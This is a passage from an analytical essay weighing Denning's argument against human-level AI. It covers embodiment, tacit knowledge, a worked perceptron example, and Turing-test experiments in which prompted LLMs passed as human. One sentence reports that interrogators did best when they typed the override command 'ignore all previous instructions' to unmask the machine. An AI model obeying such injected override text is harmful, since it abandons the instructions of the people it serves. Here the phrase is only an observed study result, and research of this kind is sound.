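AI researchers never ignored the physical world entirely. In the late 1960s, the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that planned routes between rooms and pushed boxes. Stanford University's AI laboratory worked on camera-guided mechanical hands and a vehicle that steered by sight. The *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at MIT, 1970-1971*, addressed to a US defence research agency, lists "physical world problem-solving" among the MIT laboratory's immediate goals. But these projects mostly treated the body as equipment for a reasoning program. A camera supplied data for an internal model, the program reasoned about the model, and motors carried out the resulting plan.

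Rodney Brooks attacked this design at MIT from the mid-1980s. He built robots without a central model, in layers that each connected sensing directly to action. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards places that looked interesting. Higher layers could override lower ones, but each could work without the layers above it. Brooks argued that a robot did not need a detailed internal description of the world, because it could use its sensors to look again. One of his robots, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs without a program to plan its gait. Another collected empty drink cans from offices.

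Brooks had little success in extending this approach from insect-like behaviour to human abilities. In 1993 his group began building Cog, a humanoid upper body that they hoped would learn through physical and social interaction, somewhat as an infant does. When the project ended, Cog could track faces, reach for objects and take turns in simple exchanges, but its abilities were far short of a child's. A well-known laboratory had thus spent about ten years on something close to what Denning accuses the field of neglecting. Cog's failure does not show that the idea is wrong, because this was a small academic project with slow computers.

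Two prominent critics of LLMs now argue for a similar change of direction. Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks that recognise images, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He says a four-year-old has already taken in at least as much data through the eyes as an LLM gets from its training text. He wants machines to learn world models, internal models that predict what will happen next and what an action would change. Minsky's 1955 plan was much the same. In June 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a network trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot data, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March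 2026 to develop world models.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions, made a different objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that LLMs learn to mimic what people say, when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions, and he thought they would probably prove a dead end. Developers had already begun adding reinforcement learning to LLMs by then, rewarding them for correct answers and finished tasks, but Sutton wants a system that keeps learning from experience for as long as it is used.

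Denning could cite LeCun and Sutton against LLMs, but neither supports his larger conclusion. Both expect machines to reach human-level intelligence through other methods, and neither thinks a living body is necessary. LeCun's networks learn a good deal from video, and Sutton's learning systems can train in a simulation.

Nearly everyone in AI, including most of those who build robots, has accepted the assumption that intelligence needs no living body. This helps explain why so much effort went first into logic and later into text. Cost and convenience also explain much of it. Text was cheap and plentiful, while robots were expensive and broke down, so even a researcher who thought bodies essential might well have started with text. Turing gave similar practical reasons in 1948.

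### Whether anyone aimed at the Turing test

A few people did try to build machines to pass the test. In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring an annual contest, with a gold medal and $100,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person. The contest ran until 2019, and nobody won that prize. A smaller prize went each year to the program that seemed most human, usually written by an enthusiast or a small developer. The first winner's chosen subject was "whimsical conversation", which excused replies that made no sense. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that the contest rewarded such tricks and did nothing for research, and Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to stop.

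Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 paper for a leading AI conference, that the test is a badly designed experiment, because the result depends on the judge as well as the machine, and that a machine indistinguishable from a person would not be especially useful. They compared AI with the history of flight, in which inventors succeeded once they stopped copying birds. They thought the test had damaged the field's understanding of its aims. This gives Denning some support, but Hayes and Ford wanted researchers to pursue machine intelligence without the test, while Denning doubts the whole project.

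Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook that AI researchers have devoted little effort to passing the Turing test because they thought it more important to study the principles behind intelligence. Haigh's column in *Communications of the ACM* gives a more varied history. *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology that served as an early textbook, opened with Turing's paper, which made the chapters on games and theorem proving look like steps towards his goal. After the early forecasts failed, the test disappeared from textbooks. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave AI's aims as making computers more useful and understanding the principles of intelligence.

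Some early researchers did imitate people in another sense. Newell and Simon recorded volunteers thinking aloud as they solved problems, and wrote programs to reproduce the steps. According to an essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), people in the field tried to keep this "cognitive simulation" separate from AI proper, which could use any method that worked. A simulation that made recognisably human mistakes was a success, because the purpose was to explain human thought, not to fool a judge.

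LLMs support Denning's case less than they may seem to because they converse and are initially trained to predict text that people wrote. Next-word prediction came from the statistical study of language. By 1951, Claude Shannon was studying how well people could guess the next letter of a text, in order to measure how predictable English is, and engineers later used statistical prediction in speech recognition and translation. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to tell users that it is an AI system, so it would lose Turing's game if the interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

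The test probably had more effect on what people imagine AGI to be. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued in *Science* in August 2026 that researchers largely abandoned the test as a benchmark years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussion of AGI and superintelligence. Haigh likewise regards talk of AGI as a revival of the early dream of a human-like machine. Turing's influence here is plausible, but hard to separate from that of science fiction, or from the fact that people are the obvious standard of comparison. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition compares systems with people, but a system could meet it without seeming human.

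The assumption that imitation shows intelligence therefore had little influence on what researchers built. It had some influence on how they and the public pictured the goal of AI, and Denning's claim would be much easier to defend if he limited it to that influence.

### What the other path would have contained

A field that rejected both assumptions would presumably have spent more on robots that learn by acting, like the baseball player Denning imagined in 1988. It might also have spent more on machines that support human judgement, which Denning and Arquilla recommended in 2022. This second approach has been available since at least 1960, and it did extremely well in personal computing. J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers that year, and then directed US defence money towards interactive computing. Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory received some of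 that money, invented the mouse as part of a programme to extend human intellect. Terry Winograd, whose book with Flores had influenced Denning, moved from AI to designing software for people to use.

It is also hard to call the path that AI research took a mistake. If LeCun or Sutton is right, researchers could have reached human-level AI sooner by another route, and working with text at worst delayed them. If Denning is right that tacit knowledge needs a living body and that nobody can encode it, then robots would have failed too, as would any other approach. In that case the mistake was pursuing human-level AI at all, and it would have been a mistake even if nobody had read Turing.

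## Whether tacit knowledge can be encoded in a machine

Denning's claim that no method will produce human-level AI depends on what he sees as the representation problem, that tacit knowledge resists encoding. Philosophers and sociologists have studied tacit knowledge since the 1940s, and Denning draws on several of them. They disagree about why people cannot state it, and some of their explanations make encoding it in a machine look much harder than others do.

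### Why people know more than they can say

Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, credits the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle with introducing the contrast between knowing how and knowing that. Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If doing it well meant considering a further rule, and so on, nobody would ever act. So people must be able to do some things intelligently without consulting a rule.

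This explains why a virtuoso may have no instructions to recite, but it does not count against encoding tacit knowledge in a machine. A computer's circuits also carry out an instruction without first looking up how to do so.

Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example, which the philosopher Tim Thornton quotes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), is that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. He explained that people attend from clues to the whole they make up. Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a portrait of the American civil rights campaigner Ida B. Wells, which an artist assembled from many small photographs. Anyone who examines the photographs one at a time loses sight of Wells. On Polanyi's account, people can use clues this way only while attending to the whole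 instead of the clues themselves, so a list of the clues is always incomplete. He concluded that pupils have to learn such skills by working alongside someone who has them.

A skill that people cannot explain may still have an exact description. Polanyi, for example, worked out a rule for riding a bicycle. A cyclist moving at speed v who tips by an angle α has to steer toward that side, in a curve with a radius proportional to v²/α. Cyclists do not calculate this, and learning the formula does not teach anyone to ride. But a robot with fast enough reactions might use it, as the sociologist Harry Collins has pointed out.

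In 1980, Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus described how people acquire such skills in five stages: beginner, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Beginners follow rules that ignore the situation, like a learner driver who changes gear at a set speed. With practice, people rely less on rules and more on familiarity with typical situations, and experts act without rules. According to Denning and Rousse's 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, the Dreyfuses gave two reasons why no machine can become an expert: expert performance does not consist of following rules, and a machine lacks a living body.

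Hubert Dreyfus applied the idea to language in a 1998 article, *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*. It discusses the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had argued that readers know "pen" means a playpen because they know the relative sizes of boxes, playpens and writing pens. Dreyfus answered that the context decides which facts matter. If someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the pen may well be a writing pen with a tiny box inside. He thought people's shared background is a set of social skills rather than a very long list of beliefs, so writing it out as facts is "a task one cannot even begin".

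Dreyfus's conclusion was narrower than Denning's. He wrote that "rule-following computers" cannot imitate know-how, but that a computer that speaks human language is "not in principle impossible", though he doubted that the techniques of 1998 would produce one. Whether his argument covers neural networks depends on what "rule-following" means. A network runs on exact rules of arithmetic, but none of those rules are about pens or boxes. Dreyfus had shown what is wrong with rules about the subject matter. In 1950, Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour for much the same reason. LLMs now converse in ordinary language although nobody wrote out the shared background for them. This is consistent with what Dreyfus wrote about rules, but hard to reconcile with extending his argument to all computers.

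### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins came to the subject by watching scientists in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that nobody had managed it from written sources alone. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a more extreme case. Scientists in Russia had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly a vibrating piece of it loses energy. Western laboratories first repeated the measurement successfully in 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

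He later decided that he had been mixing up three different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates them by the reason the knowledge goes unstated:

- Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for no deep reason. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to be told. People can put it into words, at least a bit at a time.
- Somatic tacit knowledge goes unstated because of how human bodies and brains work. Riding a bicycle is an example. Collins thinks that science can in principle explain it and that machines can do the same tasks.
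- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by living among the group's members. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but the others would not accept that as a proper move. Collins thinks that nobody can make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", and adds that he is not making a prophecy.

Most activities involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins writes that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective.

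In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested a claim by the management theorists Nonaka and Takeuchi that a home bread machine and its manual had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. Collins and Ribeiro made bread with and without the machine and compared what people did in each case. The machine reproduced the mechanical side of only a few of the baker's actions, and it worked because the people using it supplied the rest. Anyone assessing whether a machine has acquired a skill therefore has to count what people still do for it.

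Denning's five domains do not correspond exactly to these three kinds. The facts about horses' heads that Cyc's staff wrote down were mostly relational, since people leave them unsaid only because everyone knows them. Playing the violin involves two kinds, because the bowing is somatic and the standard for a fine performance is collective. Collins therefore supports Denning fairly well on culture but hardly at all on physical skill.

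Even the limit Collins placed on machines learning culture has shifted. Lowney recalls that Collins and Hubert Dreyfus both said computers would never drive cars. Collins's reason was that driving in traffic depends on social knowledge, but cars now drive themselves through traffic. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) says that neural networks go through something much closer to human socialisation than expert systems did. He thinks LLMs lack primary socialisation, the early learning in a family that gives a child a stable picture of the world and a sense of truth. He suggests that they might acquire an equivalent once they can understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

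Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, doubts that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge* (2013), he objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that a group possesses knowledge. If Turner is right, each person has learned a separate version from other people, and a machine would face a hard learning problem but wouldn't also have to belong to a social group.

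### Denning's inference in premises

The representation problem can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have knowledge that they cannot state.
2. Nobody can record what people cannot state.
3. Nobody can encode in a machine what nobody can record.
4. A machine can have only what someone or something has encoded in it.
5. Therefore no machine can have this knowledge.

Premise 1 is true. Some of what Denning counts as tacit is only relational, but the face example is enough to establish the premise.

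Premise 2 is false as stated. Denning and Rousse write in Communications of the ACM that performance skill "can only be demonstrated but not decomposed to bits", but microphones, cameras and motion sensors routinely turn demonstrations into bits. Denning would answer that a recording contains what a violinist produced, not the ability to produce it. That is right, but human teaching doesn't transfer the ability either. Pupils get demonstrations and corrections, and develop their own ability through practice.

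The premise that tacit knowledge cannot be encoded is more plausible if it is limited to text, which is how Denning and Rousse use it against LLMs. But people's writing can show patterns they could not describe, such as grammar rules that native speakers follow but cannot state. Experiments are needed to determine how much other tacit knowledge text reveals.

Premise 3 also fails, because a machine can learn from its own attempts. Collins gives the example of programs that become unbeatable at chess within a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves and tracking which moves lead to wins. No person recorded that knowledge beforehand. Denning proposed something similar in 1988 for his baseball robot.

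Premise 4 is true only if "encode" has a very broad meaning. If encoding means writing a description, neural networks are counterexamples, because nobody writes down what they learn. If it means putting a physical system into a state that carries the knowledge, the premise is true of machines, but it is also true of people. Denning and Rousse themselves say that performance knowledge is ingrained in "our embodied brains, nervous systems, and muscles", which are physical. A physical state therefore carries the violinist's skill, even though nobody can put that skill into words.

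The inference conflates the claim that no one can put tacit knowledge into words with the claim that no physical state can carry it. Only the second claim, which is about what matter can do rather than what people can describe, would keep tacit knowledge out of every machine. Kurt Fenstermacher made a similar objection in a 2005 abstract that appears in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, arguing that being unable to explain some knowledge does not imply that nobody can represent it formally.

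Denning could still hold that only the states of living tissue can carry human tacit knowledge. That might be true, but it does not follow from the knowledge being tacit, so he would need a separate reason for it.

### A baker and a perceptron

A small example shows how a machine can learn a judgement that nobody has stated. A baker sorts four doughs by feel into ready and not ready, but cannot say how. Someone measures each dough's stickiness and spring on a simple scale. The doughs at (1,3) and (2,3) are ready, and those at (3,1) and (3,2) are not.

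A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, can learn to sort them. It has one weight for each measurement. It multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds the results to get a score. If the score is above zero it outputs "ready", and otherwise "not ready". When the output is correct, the weights stay as they are. When it wrongly outputs "not ready", the training rule adds the dough's measurements to the weights, and when it wrongly outputs "ready", the rule subtracts them. Here both weights start at zero:

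| Dough | Baker's label | Weights before | Score | Output | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | ready | (0,0) | 0 | not ready | (1,3) |
| (3,1) | not ready | (1,3) | 6 | ready | (−2,2) |
| (2,3) | ready | (−2,2) | 2 | ready | (−2,2) |
| (3,2) | not ready | (−2,2) | −2 | not ready | (−2,2) |

After two corrections, the weights are (−2,2). The first two doughs now score 4 and −4, so the perceptron sorts all four correctly, even though the baker labeled them without giving a rule.

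Because the perceptron has only two weights, a person can read from them the rule it has learned, which is that a dough is ready if its spring is greater than its stickiness. The baker's judgement can therefore be put into words, and Denning could fairly say that it was never very tacit. Networks that recognise faces also learn by adjusting weights to fit examples, but they have far too many weights for anyone to read a rule from them. A column on Polanyi in Communications of the ACM describes the recent history of AI as a move from tasks that people can explain to tasks that they know only tacitly.

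Four doughs are too few to determine the baker's standard. The rule "ready if the spring is at least 3" fits them as well as the perceptron does, but it would accept a dough at (4,3), which the perceptron rejects. More examples would help with this, but not if the measurements were the wrong ones. If the baker also goes by smell, two doughs could both measure (2,3) while only one was ready, and no amount of training on these two numbers could separate them. This is probably the best version of Denning's worry, because the choice of what to measure may depend on knowledge that nobody has stated.

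Engineers often avoid that choice by giving a network everything a camera picks up, but the network may then learn from something irrelevant. The same column mentions that doctors' ink marks next to harmless moles could easily mislead a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. The system had been trained on the judgements of people who knew to ignore the ink.

The perceptron can also sort dough without understanding it. Its two weights contain nothing about bread or eating, and the same numbers could be used to sort bolts. If customers began to prefer a denser loaf, the baker would adjust, but the perceptron would sort dough the same way until someone supplied new labels.

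### What Denning can say in reply

Denning responds to the charge that a physical state must carry the skill by granting that tacit knowledge is in the body, but he says in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* that nobody knows which bodily states to look for. This would matter a great deal if a machine had to copy the person's internal states. The perceptron copied none of the baker's states, because someone measured the dough instead. Chess programs beat grandmasters without anyone first finding out how grandmasters see the board, which Hubert Dreyfus had not expected. Not knowing what to measure today is also a weak reason to think nobody ever will.

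The reply is stronger for judgments that depend on how people's bodies respond, such as whether a soup is too salty or a chair is comfortable. A machine could learn from records of those responses, but it would need people to keep providing them.

Denning also replies that words only represent meanings, so a system that handles words never reaches what they mean. This objection applies to LLMs but not to networks that work from measurements or images. Lowney describes an alternative from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who held that words are cues to meaning and do not have meanings themselves. On that view, even a person's words only prompt something in the listener, and the dispute is about whether anything comparable happens in a network. Denning can say that a listener draws on years of bodily experience that no LLM has had. That difference is real, but it does not by itself show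 which tasks an LLM will fail at.

His remaining reply is that a machine feels nothing. No success at sorting dough counts against that.

Denning's own phrase "machine tacit knowledge" makes his position harder to defend. Lowney, who writes as a follower of Polanyi, thinks neural networks learn something very like human tacit knowledge. Inputs that mean little separately combine into a meaningful output, and nobody can fully recover what each input contributed. If Denning accepts that networks have this kind of knowledge, he accepts that a digital machine can encode knowledge nobody has stated. In that case, the fact that human knowledge is tacit does not explain why machines can't encode it.

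Denning could try to avoid this objection by denying that networks know anything. Collins says that cats, dogs and sieves know nothing, and Thornton argues that a robot that types has no knowledge of typing, since it merely carries out a process that a typist knows how to perform. But then Denning could no longer say that people and machines each have tacit knowledge the other cannot read. He could instead say that human tacit knowledge is special because it is embodied. This is compatible with his phrase "machine tacit knowledge", since in using it he concedes that tacit knowledge in general can be encoded in a machine, but not that the human kind can. His argument would then depend on embodiment, and "the representation problem" would only be a name for its conclusion.

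### Asking for a proof

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, thinks that anyone who says AI must fail needs to prove it mathematically. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) defines AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, with cognition including perception, reasoning, language and so on. Computability is a mathematical property, so in his view only a mathematical or logical argument can establish that something is not computable, and failing to find a program for it is not enough.

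His model is the halting problem, the problem of writing a single program that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If someone had such a program, H, they could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program can exist.

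Nobody has produced a proof like this for tacit knowledge, and there may be no way to produce one. As Rapaport points out, cognition is an informal notion, and a proof needs a formal one. Someone would have to define some part of cognition exactly and then show that no program computes it. This is a particular problem for Denning, because he thinks people cannot define a tacit skill exactly. For a similar reason, optimists cannot prove in general that cognition is computable. They can only keep writing programs and seeing what they do.

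Rapaport's demand seems fair for the claim that a barrier cannot be breached. It is too strict for the claim that human-level AI is unlikely or far off, since people often have good reasons to expect a project to fail without being able to prove that it must. Rapaport concludes only that there is no known logical reason to think AI won't succeed, which doesn't rule out practical ones.

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith tried to supply the missing argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They distinguish complex systems, such as an organism, a family, a stock exchange or the climate, from simpler ones such as a car or the solar system. They argue as follows:

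1. The only way to engineer AGI is to write software that emulates the human mind and brain.
2. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts how the mind and brain behave.
3. The mind and brain are a complex system.
4. Nobody can model a complex system well enough, because its behaviour has no regular statistical distribution, and so no collection of past data represents what it will do next.
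5. AGI is therefore impossible.

Smith connects this with Polanyi. Skilled people respond to many interdependent clues in a situation. Smith thinks no machine can be trained to do this if the situation is a complex system, and he counts every human conversation as one.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that premise 4 uses "cannot" in two senses. Landgrebe and Smith give evidence that nobody can model complex systems with the mathematics now available, but conclude that nobody ever will. They cite the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but offer no comparable proof. Instead, they rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come.

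Rapaport also rejects the first two premises. He argues that AGI has to fall within the range of human intelligence, but doesn't have to reproduce anyone's brain or be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, while Rapaport thinks they only need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. His best point is that people also live among complex systems and get by with incomplete models of them. If incomplete models are good enough for people, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why such models could never be good enough for a machine.

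They are right that relying on data poses a real difficulty, since a system trained on the past can fail when circumstances change. But their point goes too far if it rules out holding a conversation. Smith himself lists producing and interpreting language among the few intellectual tasks that narrow AI has already mastered, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that conversations cannot be modelled.

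### Whether the right organisation is enough

Rapaport accepts that something without a brain could think, which fits well with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state injuries typically cause and that leads to distress and attempts to escape. A system with the right organisation would then have a mind, whether it was made of neurons, silicon or something else. Rapaport quotes a thought experiment in which visitors from another planet impress everyone with their mathematics and poetry, and turn out to contain only a mixture of gases. Most people would probably hesitate to say that the visitors cannot think. Lowney makes a similar comparison with flight, which birds and bees achieve in different ways.

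Functionalism only partly conflicts with Denning's view. The organisation that matters for having a mind might include limbs, senses and something like hunger, so functionalism allows that a mind needs a body. A functionalist could agree with Denning that a program which only processes text will never have a mind. But they would reject his claim that the body has to be biological, because a robot could in principle have the same organisation.

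Even if functionalism is true, computers might not be able to think, because the organisation of a brain might depend on continuous chemical processes that no program can reproduce closely enough. Landgrebe and Smith believe something like this.

The main objection to functionalism is that a system could have the right organisation and experience nothing. Searle uses the example of a man following a Chinese rulebook to raise a related doubt about understanding. Lowney suggests that machines may model the structure of tacit knowing without "dwelling in" the clues as a living creature does. Functionalists reply that objectors need to say what neurons add beyond their organisation. Neither side has an argument that the other accepts, so neither Denning nor his critics can treat the question of functionalism as settled in their favour.

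### Performing, understanding and feeling

Denning's remarks about tacit knowledge support three different claims: that machines cannot do what skilled people do, that they cannot understand what they are doing, and that they cannot feel anything. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

Tests can settle whether a machine performs as well as a person, provided they account for the help people give it. Only the claim about performance counts directly against AGI. The perceptron example shows that a machine can learn a tacit skill, but not that machines can learn every skill.

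Whether machines understand is harder to settle, because people mean different things by the word. Rapaport, who sees no barrier to AGI, wrote in 2024 that LLMs do not really understand, and that they lack a real ability to remember, reason, revise their beliefs, make plans and model the person they are talking to. Most of these are abilities that better systems could turn out to have. Searle meant something that a machine could lack however well it performed. Denning's statement that LLMs "cannot know or understand the meaning of what they are saying" could be taken either way. If he means abilities, he has to give up the claim when machines acquire them. If he means what Searle meant, no test can count against the claim, but it also gives no reason to expect that machines will fail at anything.

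Rapaport similarly divides feeling in two, using the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is having information available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action, and Rapaport thinks programs can probably have it. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red or being in pain. Nobody can observe it from outside, and nobody has so far explained it computationally. Denning may well be right that a robot cannot grasp how a violinist feels, but his claim is about phenomenal consciousness, and nobody knows how to test it.

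Denning and Rousse add in Communications of the ACM that LLMs cannot make commitments, since predicting the words of a promise is not the same as promising. They point out that when an LLM causes damage, people hold its designers responsible. But a company can make commitments without having feelings, since it enters into contracts and courts enforce them. Whether a machine can make commitments therefore depends at least partly on what people and their laws allow.

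Feeling matters to performance in some tasks. A person who confides in a friend usually wants the friend to care, not just to say what a caring person would say. If no machine can care, none can provide that, however good its replies are. Denning's argument is strongest for tasks like this and much weaker for judging dough or driving a car, where a machine can succeed without feeling anything.

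## Experiments with the Turing test

*True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* quotes Denning as denying that LLMs will attain the objective of the Turing test, although his 2024 column with Rousse for Communications of the ACM accepts that some can pass it. Both statements can be true if they apply different standards. A machine meets a behavioural standard if judges cannot tell its replies from a person's under set conditions. A stricter standard also requires whatever produces the replies to be like human thought. Experiments with judges and conversations cannot settle whether it is, and Turing devised his game so that nobody would have to.

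Denning's denial may also be a prediction about behaviour, since it directly follows his remark that larger LLMs will still lack culture. He may mean that a machine without culture will eventually reveal that it is a machine in conversation, a claim that experiments can test.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, carried out the most thorough test so far and reported it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). An interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once on a split screen, knowing that one was a person and the other a machine. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which was the person.

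The researchers recruited 126 psychology students from their own university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, without finding out which verdicts were right. The 1,023 games they analysed had a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

The machines were three LLMs (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows written rules. Jones and Bergen gave every LLM basic instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, as well as recent news and details that participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. In some games, they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

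The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

A score of 50 per cent means that interrogators did no better than guessing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that they were not simply guessing throughout. If they had been, ELIZA would have won about half its games, but it won 23 per cent. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games across both groups and LLaMa won 56 per cent. Jones and Bergen count both as passes because neither scored significantly below 50 per cent in either group.

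The evidence is stronger for GPT-4.5 than for LLaMa. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against students, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36 to 55 per cent. The students may have had a modest ability to spot it that the study was too small to detect. This doubt does not apply to GPT-4.5, which won well over half of its games in both groups.

An interrogator who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73 per cent of the time, so interrogators did notice some difference between the model and real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem to strangers, and that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

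Jones and Bergen attribute the five-minute limit to Turing, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it comes from his forecast, not his criterion. The same forecast includes a 30 per cent error rate, which ELIZA almost reached with the Prolific participants. That is a good reason not to use the rate as a pass mark.

To find out whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 people from Prolific, who had to continue for the full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent.

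### How instructions, judges and time change the outcome

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73 to 36 per cent. Jones and Bergen had selected the persona by trying five prompts on seven models. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The researchers did some of this work for them, much as the people using Collins and Ribeiro's bread machine supplied skills that the machine lacked.

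Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This is a fair defence of the claim that LLMs can imitate people, but it is less convincing for the claim that they know how people come across to one another, which Denning would count as tacit knowledge. However, the persona only described a character. GPT-4.5 had to know how such a person would write, and it had learned most of that from text.

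Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which are closer to those Turing imagined. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few did so, and those who did may just have been better interrogators.

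Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because people have written so much about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. If Denning expects the lack of a body to show in conversation, these questions should have exposed the machines. Many interrogators also trusted a gut feeling that they could not explain, and so used tacit knowledge to recognise a person. Those who did this with GPT-4.5 were usually wrong.

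Students did better than Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus slang and places to eat. This gives some support to Denning's point about shared culture, although the two groups also differed in other ways. The students still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student 69 per cent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the standard the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the study could easily have failed to detect a true accuracy of 60 per cent among judges.

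More time doesn't always help judges. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to distinguish human group discussions from LLM-generated ones. They did better with moderately long discussions than with very short ones, but their accuracy fell to about chance when discussions reached 16 posts, possibly because they lost focus. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators who took longer were better at identifying LLaMa. LLaMa's score with Prolific participants was also nine points lower in the 15-minute games, though that difference could be due to chance.

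Models have failed some stricter tests. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) set no time limit and let participants warm up first, and GPT-4-Turbo failed. That model is older than GPT-4.5, so its failure does not show that unlimited time would also expose newer ones. Jones and Bergen did not test AI experts as interrogators, pay people for correct verdicts or let them practise with feedback. Any of these might make people better at spotting machines. In their samples, people who knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at it.

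A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a much harder test. In 2002 they each staked $10,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the winnings to go to charity. Kurzweil bet that one would, and Kapor bet against it, partly because he thought human intelligence depends on having a body and emotions. His position is therefore close to Denning's.

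Under their rules, three judges each interview a computer and three people online, for two hours per candidate. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Two hours with each candidate is a far harder test than five minutes shared between two. But three judges are too few. If each judge had a 70 per cent chance of recognising the computer, it would still fool at least two of them about a fifth of the time, though the ranking would make an accidental win less likely. A computer that passed would have kept up the imitation through conversations long enough to cover most of what people talk about. It would then be hard to keep arguing that a machine's lack of culture must eventually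 show in what it writes.

### What a pass is evidence for

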